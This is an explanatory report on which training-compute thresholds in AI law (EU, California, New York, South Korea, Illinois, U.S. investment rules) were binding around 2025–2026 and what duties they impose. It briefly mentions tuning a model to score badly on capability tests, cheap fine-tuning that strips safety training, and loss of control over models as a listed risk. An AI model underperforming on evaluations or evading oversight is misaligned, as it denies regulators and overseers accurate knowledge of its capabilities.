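# Training-compute triggers in AI law at the end of 2025: which remained and what they require

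## What is a compute-triggered obligation?

A compute-triggered obligation is a legal duty that applies once a developer has used more than a stated amount of computation to train an artificial intelligence model. The provision that states the amount is called a compute trigger. The European Union's AI Act sets the amount at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while laws in California, New York and South Korea set it at 10^26. Most of these duties fall on the company that develops the model, but a U.S. rule on outbound investment applies to investors in certain Chinese AI developers.

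Numerical triggers are common in other fields of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, cites the U.S. Dodd-Frank Act, which subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to closer supervision, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The report describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity.

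The end of 2025 is a good date to count compute triggers because the Trump administration had by then withdrawn the U.S. federal triggers on developers. The most important was in Executive Order 14110, which had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Pressure to loosen AI rules was also strong in Europe, where the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the changes to the AI Act that became the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

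### Training compute

To train a model, a computer passes large amounts of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts. Engineers call one such calculation a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

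FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPs" for the plural and "FLOPS" for the speed.

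A law can attach a duty to the total number of operations used in training or to the speed of the hardware. Executive Order 14110 did both, with one threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs and another, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. A speed trigger applies to whoever owns the machines, whatever they run on them, while a training-compute trigger depends on what somebody has trained.

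The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for training compute, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed, and the average share of that peak they reach. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

For example, 10,000 chips might each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. That speed is plausible because it is about 40 percent of the peak the Commission gives for Nvidia's H100, 9.89 × 10^14.

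- Speed of the whole cluster: 10,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^18 operations per second.
- Time to reach 10^25: 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- Time to reach 10^26: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

A developer with 100,000 such chips would pass the European number in about three days and the Californian one in about 29.

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates the cost of training runs of both sizes. Clark assumed that H100 chips cost 2 dollars per chip-hour and that each sustained 8 × 10^14 operations per second. That is twice the speed in the example above, because he assumed a coarser number format that the hardware handles faster. A run of 10^25 operations would then take 3.47 million chip-hours and cost 6.94 million dollars, and a run of 10^26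 would cost 69.4 million. Clark multiplied both costs by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which gave 10.4 million and 104 million dollars. Both figures would double at the slower speed in the example above.

These prices are from early 2024 and cover only computing, not salaries or earlier experiments. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that pace has held, the computing that Clark priced at 104 million dollars cost roughly half as much by the spring of 2026.

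Training compute excludes inference, the operations a model performs each time somebody uses it after release. A popular model's total inference compute can be many times its training compute, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing thresholds, found no regime that attaches an obligation to inference compute.

### Why legislators chose this measure

Legislators had quantities other than training compute to choose from. Bommasani and colleagues sort the options into four groups: properties of the developer, such as its headcount; costs, including training compute; properties of the model, such as its score on a test of hacking skill; and impact, such as the number of users. A major difference between them is when they can be measured. Nobody can score a model before it exists or count its users before its release.

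A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Under the Commission's guidelines, the estimate for a common type of language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training data). A planned model with 400 billion parameters would cross 10^25 at about 4.2 trillion tokens. A recital of the AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) gives this as a reason for the rule, because training takes planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources, so a provider can know before training ends that its model will pass the threshold. A law can therefore set requirements for the training period, such as how a developer handles training data and protects the model against theft. A developer that learned only after release that it was covered could no longer change either.

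Compute also tracks cost. Ten times the operations cost about ten times as much, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without a separate exemption. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes compute-based regulation, argues that the burden on industry stays low because only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. This advantage weakens as computing gets cheaper. Clark thought it was already small at the EU's threshold. He predicted that 10^25 would cover far more companies than the EU had anticipated, since many had spent more than $10 million on a training run and very few had spent $100 million.

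Training compute is less closely related to capability. Experiments have shown that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use now matter more than they did. When the Commission chose a lower compute figure, 10^23, to help decide which models count as general-purpose, it called training compute an "imperfect proxy" but still considered it the most suitable measure at present.

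Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute trigger is harder to evade than a test of what a model can do. A company might tune a model to score badly on the test with little effect on its abilities, whereas cutting the training compute, with the same methods, makes the model worse. They add that outsiders could check the compute figure, because companies that rent out chips can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that this was not yet the practice in the three jurisdictions it examined, which all relied on figures reported by developers.

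### The number and the duty

A compute figure determines who a law covers. Legislators decide separately what those people must do, and could pair the same figure with almost any duty. Heim and Koessler split the design of such a law into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure, where to put the threshold (the compute figure), and what to require above it.

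Proposals for international agreements on AI can attach different obligations to the same compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^25 operations. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would begin licensing or monitoring at 10^25 and prohibit training only above 10^27. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would have to cancel it under the first proposal but could continue under supervision under the other two. Domestic bills have also varied. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a framework by four U.S. senators that would have used a compute threshold to require a licence before deployment.

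Heim and Koessler think that a crude measure should trigger only inexpensive, provisional requirements, and that costly or final ones should depend on a measure that follows risk more closely. They would use a compute trigger as a first filter. A company that crosses it should notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They would also allow a few precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risk is acceptable.

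A law can also narrow the group it covers by adding conditions to the compute threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than 100 million dollars. A revenue condition can also narrow the group. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size such as headcount, because some leading AI developers are small by that standard, while a large firm in another industry might be covered just for experimenting with AI.

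### Enacted, applicable, enforceable

A compute trigger can be on the books for a year or more before it affects anyone. Three terms separate the stages.

A law is enacted once the legislature has adopted it and any required signature is in place. In a hypothetical case, a parliament passes a compute law in March, but developers have no obligations under it yet.

A law is applicable once those it covers must comply with it. For example, a hypothetical law would be applicable from 1 January if developers had to file reports from that date, even if the new regulator could not yet fine anyone who failed to file.

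A compute-triggered obligation is enforceable once an authority can impose penalties for breaking it. In a hypothetical case, a regulator gains its powers a year after the obligation takes effect and then fines a developer that never made the required filing.

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, including those trained with more than 10^25 operations, became applicable on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine their providers began on 2 August 2026. On 31 December 2025 the duties were therefore applicable but not yet enforceable. In its guidelines, the Commission said that the duties were mandatory during the year before enforcement, and warned that it would fine providers that were still not fully compliant when its powers began.

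### Five kinds of duty

Compute triggers lead to duties of very different weight. Five terms cover them.

| Kind of duty | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | A duty to publish information | A developer must post a summary of its safety tests on its website. |
| Notification duty | A duty to tell a public authority something, such as that a model crossed a threshold or that an incident occurred | A developer must write to the ministry within ten days of passing 10^26 operations. |
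| Process duty | A duty to carry out an activity, such as assessing and reducing risk, with no result fixed by the law | A developer must test each model for hacking ability and act on the findings; the law names no passing score. |
| Self-set commitment | A developer's own published safety rules, which the law obliges it to follow | A developer's rules promise an outside review before each release, and the regulator fines it for skipping one. |
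| Outcome standard | A limit set by the law itself that must be met, or else the model or transaction may not go ahead | No company may release a model that fails more than 1 in 1,000 of a state laboratory's misuse tests. |

Self-set commitments and outcome standards are the hardest to tell apart because both can stop a release, but the developer writes the limit only in a self-set commitment. A developer that promised an outside review can revise its rules and promise something weaker, within whatever conditions the law puts on revisions, but it cannot revise the state laboratory's limit of 1 in 1,000. A process duty gives the developer a different kind of leeway, because the authority can object that the tests were careless or the response inadequate but has no fixed figure that the model must meet. A flat ban on training above some number of operations is also an outcome standard, with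 compute itself as the limit.

Real statutes combine these kinds, and some of their duties do not depend on the amount of training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a provider whose model meets the 10^25 threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks (a notification duty) and must evaluate the model and assess and mitigate systemic risks (a process duty). Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of the content used for training, a disclosure duty that applies whether or not the model meets the threshold.

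## Which compute triggers were binding on 31 December 2025?

Two of the five compute triggers in law on 31 December 2025 were binding. The EU's had applied to model providers since 2 August 2025, and the one in the U.S. outbound investment rule had applied to investors since 2 January 2025. California, South Korea and New York had enacted theirs, but developers did not yet have to comply.

A rule counts here if it is part of a binding instrument, such as a statute, regulation or decree, and imposes a duty or a ban when cumulative training compute exceeds a set amount. It still counts if it has other conditions, such as a minimum revenue.

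| Instrument | Number of operations | Covers | Enacted | Applicable | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| U.S. outbound investment rule | 10^23 for a duty to notify; 10^25 for a ban (10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data) | U.S. investors in certain Chinese AI developers | October 2024 | 2 January 2025 | 2 January 2025 |
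| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, still in a draft decree on 31 December 2025 | Operators of high-performance AI | January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2026, with a grace period on fines of at least a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones (as amended in 2026) | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

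Under the California law and the amended New York law, a frontier developer is a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. South Korea's "high-performance AI" must meet two conditions besides the compute threshold.

On 31 December 2025, only the outbound investment rule both applied and could be enforced. An American fund that breached it by buying into a covered Chinese developer could already be penalised. The EU's duties also applied to developers, but the Commission could not fine them for another seven months. So no authority could yet penalise an AI developer under any of the five instruments.

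California's law became applicable on 1 January 2026 and South Korea's on 22 January, raising the number of binding triggers from two to four.

On 31 December, South Korea's law had a compute trigger but no number for it. The AI Basic Act attaches safety duties to systems whose cumulative training compute reaches an amount set by presidential decree. The government had published a draft decree with the figure 10^26 but did not adopt it until January 2026. The table includes the Act because the legislature had already chosen training compute as the measure and written the duties. If only triggers with a number in force were counted, there would be four enacted triggers instead of five.

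Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote much of it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the U.S. law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### Rules that come close

Export controls on AI chips are binding and rely on a compute figure, but they are not training-compute triggers because the figure measures how much a chip can compute per second. A U.S. exporter needs a licence to ship a sufficiently fast chip to China whether or not the buyer plans to train a model with it. However, an export rule issued in January 2025 required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the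 rule and would not enforce it.

The European Commission uses a training-compute figure of 10^23 to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The figure is not binding because it comes from guidelines, which explain how the Commission reads the AI Act and have no binding force by themselves.

The United Kingdom had no statute with a compute trigger. Its government announced in July 2024 that it intended to regulate the most advanced models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Developers who let its AI Security Institute test their models did so voluntarily. *Beyond Training* lists a British code of practice for frontier AI among existing threshold regimes, but describes it as "emerging, non-statutory" and gives no compute threshold for it.

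Japan, China and Taiwan have binding rules on AI, but none sets a training-compute threshold. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act carries no penalties. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025. The Act consists mostly of principles and instructions to government bodies, including one to develop a classification of AI risks.

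### Vietnam's law of 10 December 2025

Of the exclusions, Vietnam is the hardest to settle without reading the law itself. Its National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and early drafts borrowed from the EU. *Vietnam's Draft AI Law*, a commentary on one draft by the law firm Baker McKenzie, described enhanced duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The EU's 10^25 figure applies to that category, so Vietnam might well have adopted a compute threshold too.

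The final law does not include it. Dinh (2025), in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*, reported on 25 November that a new draft reduced the obligations for general-purpose models. The version the Assembly passed two weeks later sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and has no separate class for powerful models.

Article 9 of Vietnam's AI law sets the criteria for sorting systems. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation published by the government's news service, lists them as the system's impact on human rights, safety and security, the sector in which people use it, the scope of its users, and the scale of its impact. "Scale" here refers to the system's effects, not the size of the model. LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a legal publisher's translation, gives the same criteria in nearly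 the same words. Neither translation contains a training-compute figure.

The law classifies systems by risk rather than by training compute. A small model that helps doctors diagnose patients could be high-risk, because an error could cause significant harm to health. A chatbot trained with more than 10^26 operations could be medium-risk, because it may confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the result before putting a medium-risk or high-risk system into service. The law's articles on general-purpose models commit the state to supporting research on them and to providing them as public infrastructure.

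Article 9 leaves the details to the government. Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, records that a decree with classification criteria for high-risk and medium-risk systems took effect on 1 May 2026. A compute figure could have entered Vietnamese law through that decree, but it would have to fit criteria based entirely on use and impact.

The decree could not change the count for 2025 because the law itself did not take effect until 1 March 2026. Baker McKenzie notes that providers of systems already in operation have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance.

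### Why published counts differ

Published counts of these laws range from one to three for the same period, mostly because they count different things.

A briefing written for UK politicians in January 2026 lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the laws that address extreme dangers from AI. Developers don't have to comply with the RAISE Act until a year later, so the briefing counts laws once they are enacted. It leaves out South Korea's law, which was enacted eleven months before New York's, because it covers only the United States and the EU. The American outbound investment rule is meant to keep U.S. money and expertise out of sensitive Chinese technology. It imposes no safety duties on developers, so it would not belong on a list of safety laws.

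*Beyond Training*, from September 2026, lists only one binding instrument in its table of existing training-compute regimes, the EU AI Act, which it marks as in force. The other two rows are Executive Order 14110, marked as revoked, and the British code. The table is incomplete, because by then California's and South Korea's laws had applied for about eight months and the outbound investment rule for twenty. This weakens the paper's support for its observation that no existing regime addresses inference, since it considers only three instruments, two of which bind nobody. The observation does seem to hold more widely. Illinois's 2026 law, for example, counts computation from the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not the computation that users consume after release.

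Davis Wright Tremaine also counts three laws, but all are from U.S. states (California, New York and Illinois). Two of them will not apply until 2027, and the firm leaves out every foreign law.

The number of compute triggers binding on 31 December 2025 depends on which stage of a law matters to the reader. Five are relevant to a company planning its compliance work for the next two years. Two required compliance that day, and an authority could already impose penalties under one.

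### Illinois joins the list

Illinois adopted a trigger in 2026, bringing the number enacted to six by early December of that year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The official text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. (The legislature's web page drops the superscript and prints "1026".) A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The act also adopts the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers and counts affiliates' revenue towards it, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group can qualify as large.

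Illinois phases its duties in over a year. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts and main owners. The developer must renew it every year and whenever the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty under the act.

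This duty requires paperwork about the company, and the provision gives the agency no power to refuse a filing on the ground that the model is dangerous. It therefore belongs with the notification duties, although it can keep a model out of the state, as an outcome standard can.

The heavier duties begin on 1 January 2028, when large frontier developers must publish and comply with a framework, a written account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A company that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

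The later date applies only to the framework and the audit. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours has no separate start date, so it begins with the rest of the act in January 2027. For most violations by large developers, including failing to follow their own framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

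Before Illinois acted, Utah almost became the third state with a trigger at 10^26. A bill from Republican legislator Doug Fiefia used the same compute and revenue thresholds for its heaviest duties, and it passed a House committee unanimously. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February 2026 that it considered the bill "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the next session.

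### Whether the other entries still stand

All five entries from 2025 were still law in December 2026. The EU's 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed duties for high-risk systems in a separate part of the AI Act and left the 10^25 presumption in place. The Commission's power to fine began on schedule in August. In the United States, Congress wrote an outbound investment programme into statute in December 2025 and gave the Treasury Department 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations, so the numbers in the rule may change. Four triggers therefore applied in early December 2026, and New York and Illinois were due to bring the total to six on 1 January 2027.

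The most obvious threat is to the state laws, which Congress can override through federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband grant programme.

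An executive order of this kind leaves SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place unless a court strikes them down or the states repeal them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists two other moves by the administration up to 29 November 2026. The White House published a framework for legislation in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override a conflicting state law. Neither is a statute, and Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law.

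Federal pressure may still have had an effect in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. The 2024 act covered AI used in consequential decisions, such as hiring and lending, and had no compute trigger, so replacing it does not change the count of binding triggers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. If Congress passed it, the United States would have a federal trigger on developers for the first time since Executive Order 14110 was withdrawn. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding their own requirements on how developers disclose risks, submit to outside audits and report incidents. Such requirements make up most of the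 California, New York and Illinois laws.

Trahan has since proposed to reverse much of that effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she released an outline on 19 November that would turn the clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Her full text was not yet public at the end of November. Illinois's audit requirement would probably survive if the federal version required less, but a state law that only matched the federal one might not.

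The state laws also provide for federal rules to take precedence. Under the Illinois act, the state agency will designate federal standards that are at least substantially equivalent to its own on incident reporting and audits. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and Illinois will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks the Illinois act. California and New York have similar provisions without the audit condition. A federal law could therefore take over much of the state triggers' role without repealing any of them. On 2 December 2026, however, Keith still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

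## What does the EU AI Act require above 10^25 operations?

The AI Act's requirements for all providers of general-purpose AI models are mostly about documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most models in this category are there because their training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. American and Chinese developers are therefore providers if they offer their models in the EU.

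### The presumption and the notice

A model belongs in the upper layer if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this is hard to measure, Article 51 includes a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold by delegated act, without a full new law.

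Training a model with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it belongs in the systemic-risk category. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is also in that category if it performs as well as the best models on the market, and the provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 may try to show that its model does not belong there.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Providers usually learn this before they meet the condition, because the Commission's guidelines expect them to estimate training compute before a large run begins. For example, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations on the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would pass 10^25 on day 29. The provider already knows this on the first day, so the notice is due by day 14, when the run has completed about 4.8 × 10^24 operations.

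The provider can contest the classification in the same notice. It must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them and the model stays in the category. An obvious case for a rebuttal would be an inefficiently trained model, such as one that used 2 × 10^25 operations but scores far below the leading models. The guidelines allow the provider to submit benchmark results as evidence.

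If the Commission keeps the threshold at 10^25 operations, it will become easier to argue that a model above it lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which improve every year. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations could have been among the best when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, but a similar one released in late 2026 probably would not be.

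### Designation below the number

The Commission can also add a model to the category by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission may also designate a model if it learns of systemic risks that the provider did not report.

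The Act lists the criteria for designation in an annex, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024). They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute, which the Commission can also estimate from training cost, duration or energy use. Other criteria concern what the model can do and how many people use it. For example, under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular model could therefore end up in the upper layer without coming near 10^25 operations.

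A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for new and detailed reasons, and no sooner than six months after the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The lower layer, from 10^23 operations

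To count as general-purpose under the guidelines, a model must meet the threshold of 10^23 operations and be able to generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). The Act itself gives only a rough indication of size. One of its recitals, quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), refers to models with at least a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

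The test is only indicative, so a model trained with more than 10^23 operations is not necessarily a general-purpose model. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech. It generates text and exceeds the figure, but it is not a general-purpose model because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

*Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and to give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. According to a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a provider outside the EU must also appoint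 a representative there.

The technical documentation must cover training compute, training time and energy consumption. The AI Office can therefore ask the provider of a model just below 10^25 operations for the compute figure that keeps the model out of the upper layer.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research use or requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users.

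The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Open-source providers of these models have the same duties as other providers of such models, including some that are hard to reconcile with publishing the weights. For instance, a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
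|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Under the guidelines, a company that trains an existing model further on its own data counts as a provider only if that training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

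Few companies outside the large laboratories train at that scale, and the European Commission expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional cases. Those who do have to document only their own changes. But compute is a weak measure of how much a modification matters, because fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training can take very little of it. The person who does this may therefore have none of these duties.

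### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also have adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

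artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. A model that could help thousands of criminals break into hospital networks might meet this definition, but a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice does not.

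Three of the four duties concern process, and the fourth is to report incidents. Article 55 does not set a minimum test score or a maximum level of risk. The Act also does not specify how many tests to run, what counts as adequate security, or how many days "without undue delay" allows.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a group of academics and industry stakeholders wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with the help of the AI Office, producing three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

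The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) asks signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. It sets out the requirements of Article 55 as a sequence of steps.

1. **Write a framework.** The provider describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must finish this document within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model is in the category, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives a copy, and the provider must review the framework every year.
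2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must also look for others.
3. **Analyse them.** The provider tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
4. **Decide whether to proceed.** The provider compares the results with the risk tiers in its framework and determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
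5. **Submit a model report.** This explains the results and why the provider considers the risk acceptable. The AI Office must normally have it by the time the model goes on the market.

Risk tiers are the most important part of the fourth step. A tier is a measurable level of danger, usually defined by something the model can do. For example, a company might define one cyber tier as finding known flaws in outdated software and a higher one as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The framework must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company also describes the safeguards it expects to need at each tier and allows a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model.

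If the risk is not acceptable, a signatory must add safeguards, restrict or delay the release, or withdraw a model already on the market, and then assess the risk again. Each signatory writes its own risk tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can object if the tiers are careless.

A company preparing a framework can start from a public-domain template by METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The template has sections on how long the company expects a model to take to reach a higher tier, and on "similarly safe or safer models". The Code lets a provider do less testing on such a model if it can show that the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the full process.

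The Code also requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model qualifies for that shortcut or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Article 55 itself requires only evaluation and adversarial testing, and one of the Act's recitals allows the testing to be internal or external. A provider that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that testing by its own staff was enough, although Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described testing by outside experts as an obligation of the AI Act.

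The deadlines for incident reports come from the Code too. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates until it has resolved the incident. The AI Act itself sets no deadline in days for these models, although the law firm BCLP attributes the two-day and five-day limits to it.

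CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and suggested it could influence norms elsewhere. Signing is voluntary, so the chapter's influence depends partly on how many companies follow it.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Tech Policy Press. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

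A company that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same duties under the Act, but Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. xAI must demonstrate alternative means for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything the Code covers.

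Signing the Code does not prove compliance, but signatories can rely on it to demonstrate that they meet their obligations until a harmonised standard exists. Only such a standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give them a legal presumption of conformity. Signing may also reduce a fine, because *Article 101* requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount.

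### Older models and the Digital Omnibus

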